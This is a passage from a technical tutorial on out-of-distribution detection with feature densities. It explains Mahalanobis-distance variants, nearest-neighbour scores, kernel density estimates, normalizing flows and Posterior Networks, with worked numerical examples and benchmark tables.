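For a small $\varepsilon$, the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute slopes over all pixels. The perturbation therefore helps when the score is steeper around familiar images than around unfamiliar ones. ODIN uses the same technique with the softmax confidence.

*Layer combination* uses features from several depths of the network. At the end of each block of layers, the method averages the activations over the image, fits class means and a shared covariance, and computes a score $M_\ell$. The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$. Early layers keep details of the input that the last layer may have discarded. In a DenseNet, another image network, Lee and colleagues found that scores from earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the score from the last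 layer.

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ come from a logistic regression trained to distinguish in-distribution images from OOD ones. The same data were used to train the regression and to choose $\varepsilon$: 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset used in the test. The detector that caught 96.4% of the house numbers had therefore been tuned on other house numbers. ODIN was tuned on the same kind of data, so comparing the two is fair, but neither figure can be used to predict how well the detector would do on kinds of images nobody had anticipated. Of the Mahalanobis results in the table, only the 54.5% was obtained without using OOD images for tuning.

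Lee and colleagues answered this objection by tuning on adversarial versions of the training images, made with a one-step attack called FGSM, instead of on real OOD images. The table gives the share of OOD images that a ResNet detected with both additions. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Known data | OOD data | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial images | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images |
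|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 31.6% |

The method keeps its lead over ODIN, so the reply partly succeeds. But with CIFAR-100 as the known data, detection of house numbers falls by more than half, so much of the original performance there came from tuning on house-number images.

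Other researchers have been wary of the layer weights for this reason. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left them out of its experiments, citing earlier findings that tuning on an OOD validation set biases a detector towards that set. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, showed the bias directly by refitting the weights with different OOD validation sets. Shallow layers received the most weight for tissue images, intermediate layers for endoscopic video and deep layers for ImageNet. Even two sets of new classes for ImageNet led to different weights. In the same paper's benchmarks, Lee and colleagues' weighted ensemble had a mean OOD AUROC of 0.984 on medical images, where the bare score had 0.835, but 0.544 on ImageNet, where the bare score had 0.898.

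Later work has mostly dropped both additions and used the last layer before the output. In recent tables of results, "Mahalanobis" usually means the score without either addition.

### Estimating the covariance

The score depends on the inverse of $\Sigma$, which is more fragile than $\Sigma$ itself. We can see why by rotating the feature space. A covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_d$, its *eigenvectors*, along which the data are uncorrelated. The variance along $v_j$ is the *eigenvalue* $\lambda_j$. In these coordinates the squared distance is a plain sum:

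$$D_c^2(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\bigl(v_j\cdot(z-\mu_c)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda_j$ gives the most weight to the directions in which the training data varied least, where a small error in the estimated variance also changes the distance most. With few examples, estimates of the smallest eigenvalues tend to be too low, which inflates the distances of ordinary new inputs. With fewer examples than features, some estimated eigenvalues are zero and the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse.

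The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\rho=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma+\rho\,\bar\lambda\,I,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator computes the mixing weight $\rho$ from the data by a formula. In the two-feature example, $\rho=0.1$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to about 3.81 and 0.44. The point (2, 0) stays at a squared distance of about 1, while (0, 2) moves from 16 to about 9.

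Whether shrinkage matters depends on the number of examples per feature. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested it on requests to virtual assistants, using 768 features from a language model. With five examples per class, shrinkage beat the plain estimate on every dataset. One dataset, CLINC150, has 150 classes, so five examples per class give only 750 vectors, too few for an invertible covariance matrix. With ten examples per class, or 1,500 vectors, the plain estimate was competitive. Detection also became harder as the number of known classes grew. Going from 3 classes to 20 reduced the distance from an unfamiliar request to the nearest class mean by 20%, because more means leave less empty space between them.

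An ImageNet classifier has far more data. *MM++* (2026) compared the plain estimate with Ledoit–Wolf on a vision transformer, using the full training set and a subset of 115,000 images. It found the plain estimate stable for a single layer of length-normalised features. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses Ledoit–Wolf for features of individual objects within an image. It also computes the class means from the detector's predicted labels, so it needs no hand-labelled data.

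### Subtracting what all the classes share

Even with a good covariance estimate, the Mahalanobis distance can work poorly when the new classes resemble the old ones. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They split the squared distance into one term per eigenvector. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images were clearly farther out than in-distribution ones. In the remaining directions, both kinds of images had similar distances, but there were so many of these directions that they dominated the sum.

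The uninformative terms add noise to the score as well as a constant. If the features are Gaussian, each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so 500 of them add about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. That variation can hide a difference of 20 in the informative directions. Ren and colleagues confirmed the effect with simulated Gaussian data in which the unfamiliar points differed in only one dimension. The Mahalanobis score had an OOD AUROC of 0.83, even though that dimension separated the two groups perfectly.

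Their *Relative Mahalanobis* score fits one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features regardless of class. It then subtracts the squared distance under that Gaussian:

$$D_{\text{rel},c}^2(z)=D_c^2(z)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

The confidence score is again the negative of the smallest value over the classes. In the simulation it had an AUROC of 1.

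Suppose the class in the two-feature example is the middle one of three equally common classes, with means at −4.24, 0 and 4.24 on the first feature and at 0 on the second. The first feature then has an overall variance of 16, which is the variance of 4 within each class plus 12 from the spread between the means. The second feature doesn't separate the classes, so its overall variance is still 0.25. For the point (2, 0), the relative score is $1-2^2/16=0.75$. For (0, 2), it is $16-16=0$.

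The order of the two points has reversed. The point (0, 2), which was by far the more unusual, now has the same score as the class mean. This helps if the second feature varies for reasons unrelated to class or novelty. But the point (0, 20) also scores 0, although no training example was near it. The score can't detect an input that is unusual only in a direction the classes share.

Apart from constants, the difference between the two distances is the logarithm of the density of the nearest class divided by the density of all the training data. This resembles Bayes' rule, where dividing by the feature density removes it from a class probability. But here the denominator is one broad Gaussian instead of the actual mixture of classes, so the ratio still decreases far from the data in directions that separate the classes.

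Ren and colleagues tested the score on images, assistant requests from the CLINC data, and a genomics benchmark. Some of the networks had been *pre-trained* on a large general dataset, and some of those had also been *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on the known classes.

| Known data and OOD data | Network | Mahalanobis, OOD AUROC | Relative, OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
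| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | vision transformer, pre-trained only | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | vision transformer, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CLINC requests | language model, pre-trained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC requests | language model, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Genomics | trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Genomics | sequence model, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The gains are largest for networks not trained on the task, whose features describe many things besides the known classes. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't separate classes, which leaves little to subtract.

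Genomics is an exception. The plain score's AUROC reached 0.66 early in training, when test accuracy was 82%, then fell to 0.53 as accuracy rose to 86%. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off. Somebody using the plain score could therefore make the detector worse while improving the classifier, and not notice.

The subtraction can worsen detection on other kinds of data. In the benchmarks by Krumpl and colleagues, Relative Mahalanobis raised the mean OOD AUROC from 0.808 to 0.865 on natural images but lowered it from 0.835 to 0.629 on medical images. Many of the medical tests involve different equipment or a different part of the body, so what makes these images unusual may well lie in directions that the known classes share.

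*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance itself dynamically. It reports an average OOD AUROC of 0.798 on new classes similar to the training classes, against 0.688 for the plain Mahalanobis score. The adjustment also improved Relative Mahalanobis, so the two corrections are not entirely redundant.

### Feature length

By 2025, the Mahalanobis score was among the best detectors for some ImageNet networks but poor for others that classified equally well. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vector, $\lVert z\rVert$.

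They compared a SwinV2 network, 87.1% accurate on ImageNet, with a vision transformer that was 84.5% accurate. The OOD images came from NINCO, a set of photographs whose compilers removed any that belonged to an ImageNet class. Thresholds set to accept 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images for the more accurate network and 31.3% for the other.

If a class's features were Gaussian in about 1,000 dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. The squared length averages $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$ plus the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, and in high dimensions it stays close to that average. The vision transformer's features roughly followed this pattern. In the SwinV2 network, lengths varied widely within and between classes, and a few were extreme.

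The variation distorts the score because short features tend to lie close together. Suppose class A has its mean at (10, 0) and a variance of 4 in each direction, while class B has its mean at (0, 2) and a variance of 0.16. If they are equally common, the shared variance is 2.08, which is far too large for B. An unfamiliar input at (−2, 0) then has a squared distance of only $8/2.08\approx3.8$ from B's mean, compared with 50 if B's own variance were used. An ordinary member of A at (10, 4), two standard deviations from its mean, has a squared distance of 7.7, so the detector would reject it before the unfamiliar input.

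Müller and Hein found this pattern in the SwinV2 network. Images with short features had small distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector missed OOD images with short features. Detection improved when they lengthened the features of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. The effect also explains some failures on blank or single-coloured images, which produce weak activations throughout the network and so have short features and small Mahalanobis distances.

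Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

It then computes the means, the covariance and the score from these normalised features. In the example with classes A and B, both classes now have a similar spread. The squared distance is about 7 for the ordinary image and more than 90 for the unfamiliar one.

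To see whether normalising made a shared covariance more realistic, Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance deviated from the shared variance, averaged over all directions and classes. The table shows this deviation and the average false-positive rate on five OOD datasets. Lower is better for both.

| Network | Deviation, plain | Deviation, normalised | False positives, plain | False positives, normalised |
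|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| Vision transformer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Normalising helped where the lengths were uneven and hurt slightly where they were not. This is useful in practice because anyone can check the lengths on the training data, without OOD images.

Over 44 ImageNet networks, the average false-positive rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO alone it fell by 10.9 points. One network, whose rate dropped from 95.5% to 44.5%, accounts for more than one point of the 7.6-point average reduction, but only three networks failed to improve. Two of those three are vision transformers trained with the same recipe as the one in the table. Normalising also improved Relative Mahalanobis, from 41.8% to 38.9%, though plain Mahalanobis++ was still better on average.

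Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images such as noise, counting a test as failed if at least 10% of the images were classified as in-distribution. The plain score failed 10 tests on SwinV2 and 14 on a network pre-trained with image captions, while Mahalanobis++ failed none on either network.

### Which directions dominate

Ren and colleagues' analysis might suggest keeping only the high-variance directions. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested this on a range of pre-trained image networks by computing the score with only the first $K$ eigenvectors, in order of decreasing variance, and then with only the last $K$.

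Which directions are useful depends on the network and the OOD data. Some networks reached nearly their best false-positive rate with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. For one vision transformer without fine-tuning, the best result came mainly from the low-variance directions. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ magnifies small deviations in those directions, and in that network the magnified deviations helped detect OOD images. A large average gap between OOD and in-distribution images didn't guarantee good detection, because the scores could vary enough to overlap.

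Janiak and colleagues then looked for properties of the training features that predict how well the score works. One is the *local intrinsic dimension* $m$, roughly the number of directions in which a point's near neighbours spread out. The other is the slope $s$ of the logarithm of the within-class eigenvalues, which describes how quickly variance drops from one direction to the next. Across networks, a lower product $m\lvert s\rvert$ correlated with better detection.

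They used this product to choose how strongly to normalise. Their transformation is

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}},$$

which keeps a feature vector's direction and changes its length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0$ it leaves the features alone, and with $\beta=1$ it gives Mahalanobis++. The best exponent varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative. The method computes $m\lvert s\rvert$ for a range of exponents on held-out training images and picks the most pronounced turning point, with no OOD data.

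Over 12 networks, the average false-positive rate was 35.3% with the chosen exponent, 36.0% with Mahalanobis++ and 37.2% with the plain score. The main benefit of choosing the exponent is avoiding the increase that normalising occasionally causes. On one vision transformer, the rate was 35.7% with the plain score, 38.7% with Mahalanobis++ and 35.8% with the chosen exponent. The selection rule is largely empirical, since the turning point is a maximum for most networks and a minimum for others.

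### Variants from 2026

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to all the classes, where earlier scores used only the smallest. An image from a known class tends to be close to one mean and far from all the others, while an unfamiliar image has a less pronounced minimum. Their score adds the variance of the distances to Mahalanobis++:

$$S(x)=-\min_c D_c^2(\hat z)+\alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\bigl[D_c^2(\hat z)\bigr].$$

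Suppose two images each have a squared distance of 10 to the nearest of ten class means, but the squared distance to each of the other nine means is 100 for the first image and 40 for the second. Mahalanobis++ gives both images the same score. The variances of their ten squared distances are 729 and 81, so the added term separates them.

On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the term raised the OOD AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886 and cut the false-positive rate from 47.4% to 44.7%. It can't replace the distance, since variance alone had an AUROC of only 0.599. Kim and Yoon derive the term from *neural collapse*, the tendency of a classifier late in training to pull each class's features towards their mean and to space the means equally far apart. Spacing the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes equally requires at least 999 dimensions. The AUROC rose by about 0.012 for two networks with more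 than 1,000 features and by 0.003 for a vision transformer with 768.

The weight $\alpha$ has a milder form of the problem with Lee and colleagues' layer weights, because Kim and Yoon chose it on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five OOD datasets in the test. For a ResNet-50, setting it to 0.2 instead of 0.05 lowered the validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. They also tried a ratio of the two terms, which needs no $\alpha$, and it did slightly better than the tuned sum on the ResNet-50.

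Krumpl and colleagues return to the idea of combining layers, but without learned weights. Their method, PRISM, merges the features before fitting any density:

1. Average the activations of each selected layer over the image, and divide each layer's vector by its length so that no layer dominates.
2. Join the vectors into one long feature vector.
3. Find the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most over the training data, and compute the Mahalanobis score within them.
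4. Compute the squared length of whatever part of the vector lies outside those directions, called the *residual*.
5. Multiply the squared distance by the residual. A larger product means lower confidence.

With the same settings throughout, PRISM had a mean OOD AUROC of 0.939 over natural, medical and industrial images, against 0.891 for Mahalanobis++ and 0.890 for Lee and colleagues' ensemble. The gain was largest on medical images, from 0.841 to 0.949, and almost nil on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, from 0.899 to 0.900. Lee and colleagues' ensemble was still better when representative OOD images were available for tuning, as in the medical benchmark, where it reached 0.984.

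On medical images, the residual was more useful than the Mahalanobis distance, and it worked better alone than when the two were multiplied. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance was much stronger. Multiplying the two avoids having to choose a weight, but a small residual can then cancel out a large distance.

Merging layers also makes the covariance hard to invert again, because the joint vector is longer and its parts are correlated. PRISM avoids the smallest eigenvalues by using only 512 directions to compute the distance. *MM++*, which also merges several layers, keeps the full matrix and uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which was not needed for a single normalised layer.

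## Nearest neighbours, kernels, normalizing flows and pseudo-counts

A Gaussian describes a class by its centre and spread, so it fits badly if the class's features form two clusters or a curved band. With two clusters, the Gaussian's density is highest midway between them, where there may be no training data. Other density models avoid this by taking their shape from the training features, but they need more memory or more training. Like the Gaussian, they also work less well when there are many features.

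### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps up. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, applied it to the features of the last hidden layer. They use only the training examples of the predicted class $\hat y$. Apart from a constant, the density is

$$\hat q(z\mid \hat y)\propto\frac{1}{N_{\hat y}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=\hat y}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

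The *bandwidth* $\sigma$ sets the width of the bumps. Suppose there is one feature, with training examples at 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the average on the right-hand side for a new input between the examples and for one well outside them.

| Bandwidth | Input at 0.5 | Input at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about $10^{-11}$ | about $10^{-174}$ |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

If the kernel bandwidth is too small, the density estimate has gaps between neighbouring examples, and if it is too large, a point outside the data gets almost the same density as one inside it. People usually choose the bandwidth that maximizes the likelihood of the training data, leaving each example out of its own density estimate. Otherwise, the narrowest bandwidth would always give the highest likelihood.

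When the bandwidth is very small or very large, the kernel average ranks inputs within a class the same way a simpler score would. With a very small bandwidth, the nearest example dominates the sum, so the ranking depends only on the distance to that example. With a very large one, each exponential is close to $1-\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, so the average depends only on the distance to the class mean.

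A useful value between these extremes is harder to find when there are many features. If a class has 256 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the squared distance between two members averages 512, with a standard deviation of about 45. With $\sigma^2=10$, an example whose squared distance from the input is 45 below average counts 90 times as much as an average example, so a handful of neighbours determine the estimate. With $\sigma^2=1000$, it counts only 5% more, so near and far examples contribute almost equally. The method also has to store the features of all the training examples and compute the input's distance to every one in the predicted class.

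Feinman and colleagues wanted to detect adversarial images, so they attacked correctly classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On MNIST, the density of their features fell for at least 90% of the images under every attack. On CIFAR-10, the share ranged from 70% under FGSM, a one-step attack, to 99% under an iterative attack that continued well after the label had changed.

The method measures density under the class the network predicts, so it fails when an attack moves an image close to training examples of the wrong class. To address this, Feinman and colleagues added a second score, the variance of the network's outputs over 50 runs with randomly chosen units switched off. The two scores complement each other, because variance can also miss attacks. It rose for only 4% of the images under the long iterative attack on CIFAR-10. A logistic regression on both scores separated adversarial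 images from ordinary and noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. The researchers trained and tested the regression on the same kinds of attack, so these figures don't show how well it would detect a new kind.

### Distance to the *k*-th neighbour

A kernel estimate fixes the width of a neighbourhood and measures how much data lies inside. A nearest-neighbour estimate fixes the amount of data and measures the width. Let $r_k(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest training example. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of that radius has volume $V_d\,r_k(z)^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, the probability that a training example falls there is $q(z)V_d\,r_k(z)^d$. The observed share is $k/N$. Setting the two equal gives

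$$\hat q(z)=\frac{k}{N\,V_d\,r_k(z)^d},\qquad \log\hat q(z)=\log\frac{k}{N V_d}-d\log r_k(z).$$

The first term of the logarithm is the same for every input, so ranking inputs from smallest to largest distance to their $k$-th neighbour also ranks them from highest to lowest estimated density.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) divides every feature vector by its length and uses $-r_k(z)$ as the confidence score. The normalised vectors lie on a sphere of $d-1$ dimensions, so $d-1$ replaces $d$ in the density formula. This does not change the ranking of inputs. The density values themselves are too sensitive to distance to be useful. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, a neighbour 1% farther away implies a density about 700 million times lower.

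They compared the score with the Mahalanobis distance on ordinarily trained networks and on networks trained with a *contrastive* loss, which pulls examples of the same class together. The table gives the average false-positive rates.

| Known data | Training | Mahalanobis | $k$-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 87.4% | 54.7% |
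| ImageNet | contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |

The averages hide large differences between OOD datasets. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis was better on three of the five, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but much worse on two collections of scenes. On ImageNet with ordinary training, the neighbour score had a slightly lower average rate than ODIN (54.7% against 56.5%), entirely because of photographs of textures, where its rate was 10.9% against ODIN's 50.2%. ODIN was better by 9 to 12 points on each of the other three datasets.

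Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage over Mahalanobis to dropping the Gaussian assumption. Their evidence is that each class's features failed a statistical test of normality. With hundreds or thousands of examples, such a test can reject normality even when the features are close to Gaussian, so failing it doesn't show that the departure harms detection.

Length normalisation, rather than the choice of density model, may also explain some of the gap in the table. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it lowered the neighbour score's false-positive rate by 61 points. Familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so without normalisation familiar images could also be farther from their neighbours. The original Mahalanobis score doesn't normalise. Müller and Hein compared the distribution of features with a Gaussian along a few directions, and found that normalising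 shortened the distribution's long tails in three of four networks and made little difference in the fourth.

Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues found that using a random 1% of the images, with $k$ reduced in proportion from 1,000 to 10, raised the false-positive rate on the contrastive network only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Even with all the training images, scoring took about 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 36 for their Mahalanobis baseline.

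Choosing $k$ involves the same compromise as choosing the bandwidth. A small $k$ makes the estimate noisy, and a large one averages over a wide region. A large $k$ also gives low confidence to ordinary members of rare classes. For example, if a class has only 200 training examples and $k$ is 1,000, the $k$-th neighbour of any member belongs to another class.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding the neighbour distance gives the same decisions as an optimal detector that uses the estimated density. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar data are rare. The strength of the result also depends on the accuracy of the density estimate, and the bound they cite for the estimate's error contains the term $(k/N)^{1/(d-1)}$. For their ImageNet settings this term is 0.997, but it would have to be close to zero to guarantee an accurate estimate.

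*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives a theorem, for a related method, on how well nearest neighbours recover the high-density region of a class. If the data lie on or near a smooth, low-dimensional surface, the error depends on the dimension of that surface and not on the number of features. Convergence can still be slow, though. Replacing $d-1$ with 10 in the term above gives 0.49.

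### Comparing the neighbours' labels

Two methods from 2018 use the labels of nearby training examples as well as their positions. Jiang and colleagues' *trust score* first removes a chosen fraction of each class's training examples, those with the lowest nearest-neighbour density. It then compares the distance from $z$ to the nearest remaining example of any other class with the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class:

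$$\xi(z)=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}.$$

If an input is at a distance of 1 from the predicted class and 3 from the nearest other class, the score is 3. If the distances are reversed, the score is 1/3, and the input is closer to another class's training data than to the predicted class's. Adding 1,000 to both of the original distances gives a score of 1003/1001, or about 1.002. Inputs far from every class therefore score close to 1, which ranks them below well-supported predictions but above predictions where another class is closer, whereas a density score would rank them last.

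Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high enough score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low enough score means it disagrees. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, because even the best classifier is often wrong on ambiguous inputs.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on small tabular datasets, the trust score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence. It brought little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Using different layers of the network, or reducing the features to 20 dimensions, made little difference. On a small digits dataset, the advantage also shrank as they trained the network to higher accuracy.

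*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* looks for disagreement at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, describe the procedure:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the new input.
2. For each candidate label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that carry a different label.
3. Make the same count for several hundred held-out examples, using their true labels.
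4. Give each candidate label a $p$-value, the share of held-out examples with a count at least as high. Predict the label with the largest $p$-value and report that value as the *credibility*.

With three layers there are 225 neighbours. If 45 of them have a label other than "4", and 150 of 750 held-out examples have at least 45 neighbours whose labels differ from the example's own, the $p$-value for "4" is 0.2. For inputs from the same distribution as the held-out examples, the true label's $p$-value falls below 0.1 at most about 10% of the time, so a credibility threshold of 0.1 rejects at most about 10% of them.

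Papernot and McDaniel measured credibility below 10% on images from new classes and on geometrically transformed images, while softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. Taking the label from the neighbours instead of the output layer hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN.

Credibility ignores how far away the neighbours are, so it isn't a density. An unfamiliar input gets low credibility only if its neighbours disagree with one another, within a layer or between layers. Searching every layer also takes a lot of computation, since the early layers can have tens of thousands of activations per image. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use an approximate search that compares the input only with likely neighbours.

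### Normalizing flows

A *normalizing flow* is a neural network $g$ that turns the features into new coordinates $u=g(z)$, in which the training data should follow a standard Gaussian. The transformation must be invertible, so that no two feature vectors end up at the same point. The density of the original features then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log q(z)=\log\mathcal N\bigl(g(z);0,I\bigr)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

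The first term is high if $g(z)$ lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second measures how much $g$ stretches or shrinks the space around $z$. For example, if $g$ halves a region's width along one direction, the same probability occupies half the volume, so the density in the original coordinates is half the density in the new ones.

A flow can fit skewed features better than a Gaussian can. Suppose a single feature is always positive and its logarithm follows a standard Gaussian, so $g(z)=\log z$. At $z=10$, the Gaussian density of $\log 10\approx2.3$ is 0.028. Multiplying by the slope of $g$ there, 1/10, gives $q(10)\approx0.0028$. At $z=-2$ the density is zero. A Gaussian fitted directly to the feature, with the same mean and variance, has a density of about 0.0001 at 10 and 0.044 at −2. It therefore gives a much higher density to −2, which never occurs, than to 10, which sometimes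 does. Many networks pass their features through ReLU units, so the features can't be negative and are often skewed in this way.

In practice, $g$ is a chain of simple steps. A common one, the *affine coupling* step, splits the features into two halves $z_a$ and $z_b$ and computes

$$u_a=z_a,\qquad u_b=z_b\odot e^{s(z_a)}+t(z_a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The functions $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks and needn't be invertible. Since $u_a$ equals $z_a$, we can always recompute $s$ and $t$, subtract the shift and undo the scaling. The log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s(z_a)$. The next step swaps the roles of the halves.

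Training maximises the average of $\log q(z_i)$ over the training features. The determinant prevents a trivial solution in which the flow shrinks every feature vector to nearly zero, because this would make the first term large but the determinant tiny.

*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a flow with four coupling steps to the 512 length-normalised features of a ResNet-18. Its scale and shift networks have 1,024 hidden units each, which comes to about 8.4 million weights, compared with about 131,000 distinct entries in a shared covariance matrix for the same features. Normalising places all the vectors on the surface of a sphere. Because that surface has no volume, a flexible enough flow can raise the likelihood without limit by concentrating its density there. This increase doesn't help identify which normalised inputs are familiar, and a common remedy is to add a little noise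 during training.

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) compares mixtures of Gaussians with two kinds of normalizing flow within the same method. All worked reasonably well, but the flows generally scored higher. The method trains the network and the density model together and uses few features, so the result may not carry over to a fixed classifier with hundreds of features.

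Researchers continued to develop flows on features in 2025. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fits flows and Gaussian mixtures to features from large pre-trained image models to detect both new kinds of objects and covariate shift. For industrial inspection, *Multi-Flow* (2025) keeps a pre-trained feature extractor fixed and trains only the flow, because earlier flows fitted to raw images had detected anomalies poorly. It scores each location in the image. *ResAD++* (2025) also uses abnormal examples, and its flow maps normal features to a Gaussian centred at zero and abnormal ones to a Gaussian centred elsewhere. This should help with defects like those in training, but the result no longer depends only on the density of normal data.

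### Pseudo-counts

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), separates methods that fit a density after training from those that learn it together with the network. Posterior Networks, the method of Charpentier and colleagues, belong to the second group. An encoder maps the input to a few features $z$, and a separate flow for each class gives a density $q(z\mid c)$. Multiplying this by the number of training examples $N_c$ gives a *pseudo-count*, which plays the part of the number of examples of class $c$ observed at $z$. The method adds 1 to each pseudo-count and divides by the total:

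$$\alpha_c=1+N_c\,q(z\mid c),\qquad \bar p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_k\alpha_k}.$$

The numbers $\alpha_c$ are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. The fractions $\bar p_c$ are its mean. A larger total $\sum_k\alpha_k$ makes the distribution narrower, meaning that more data support the probabilities.

Suppose there are ten classes with 5,000 training examples each.

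| Class densities at $z$ | Total $\sum_k\alpha_k$ | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for one class, 0 for the others | 60 | 51/60 = 0.85 |
| 0.01 for two classes, 0 for the others | 110 | 51/110 = 0.46 |
| 0 for every class | 10 | 1/10 |

The second input is ambiguous and the third is unfamiliar. Neither has a high class probability, but their totals differ greatly, so the method distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The added ones make this possible. Without them, the formula would be Bayes' rule, and the feature density would cancel. With $C$ classes and $N$ training examples in all, the mean is

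$$\bar p_c=\frac{1+N q(z)\,P(c\mid z)}{C+N q(z)},$$

which approaches the class posterior $P(c\mid z)$ where density is high and $1/C$ where it is low.

Each density integrates to one, so a class's pseudo-counts integrate to $N_c$ over the whole feature space. Raising them in one region lowers them elsewhere, so the method needs no OOD examples in training. The loss is the usual classification cross-entropy, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, minus a small multiple of that distribution's entropy. The entropy term discourages overly narrow distributions.

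Charpentier and colleagues measured OOD detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. With a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as OOD data, the total $\sum_k\alpha_k$ scored 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the variance of the network's outputs when units were randomly switched off. On sensor readings from electric motors, with two classes left out of training, the total scored 0.89, compared with 0.51 for an ensemble of networks. When they fitted the flows to an already trained network instead of training the two jointly, the score on the sensor data fell to 0.72.

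Charpentier and colleagues also found that performance dropped when $z$ had too many dimensions. A possible reason is that the pseudo-count shrinks as dimensions are added. If a class is a standard Gaussian with 5,000 examples, the pseudo-count at its centre is $5000/(2\pi)^{d/2}$, which is about 800 with two dimensions, 20 with six and 0.5 with ten. With ten dimensions, even the most typical member of the class gets a probability of only 0.14 for that class.

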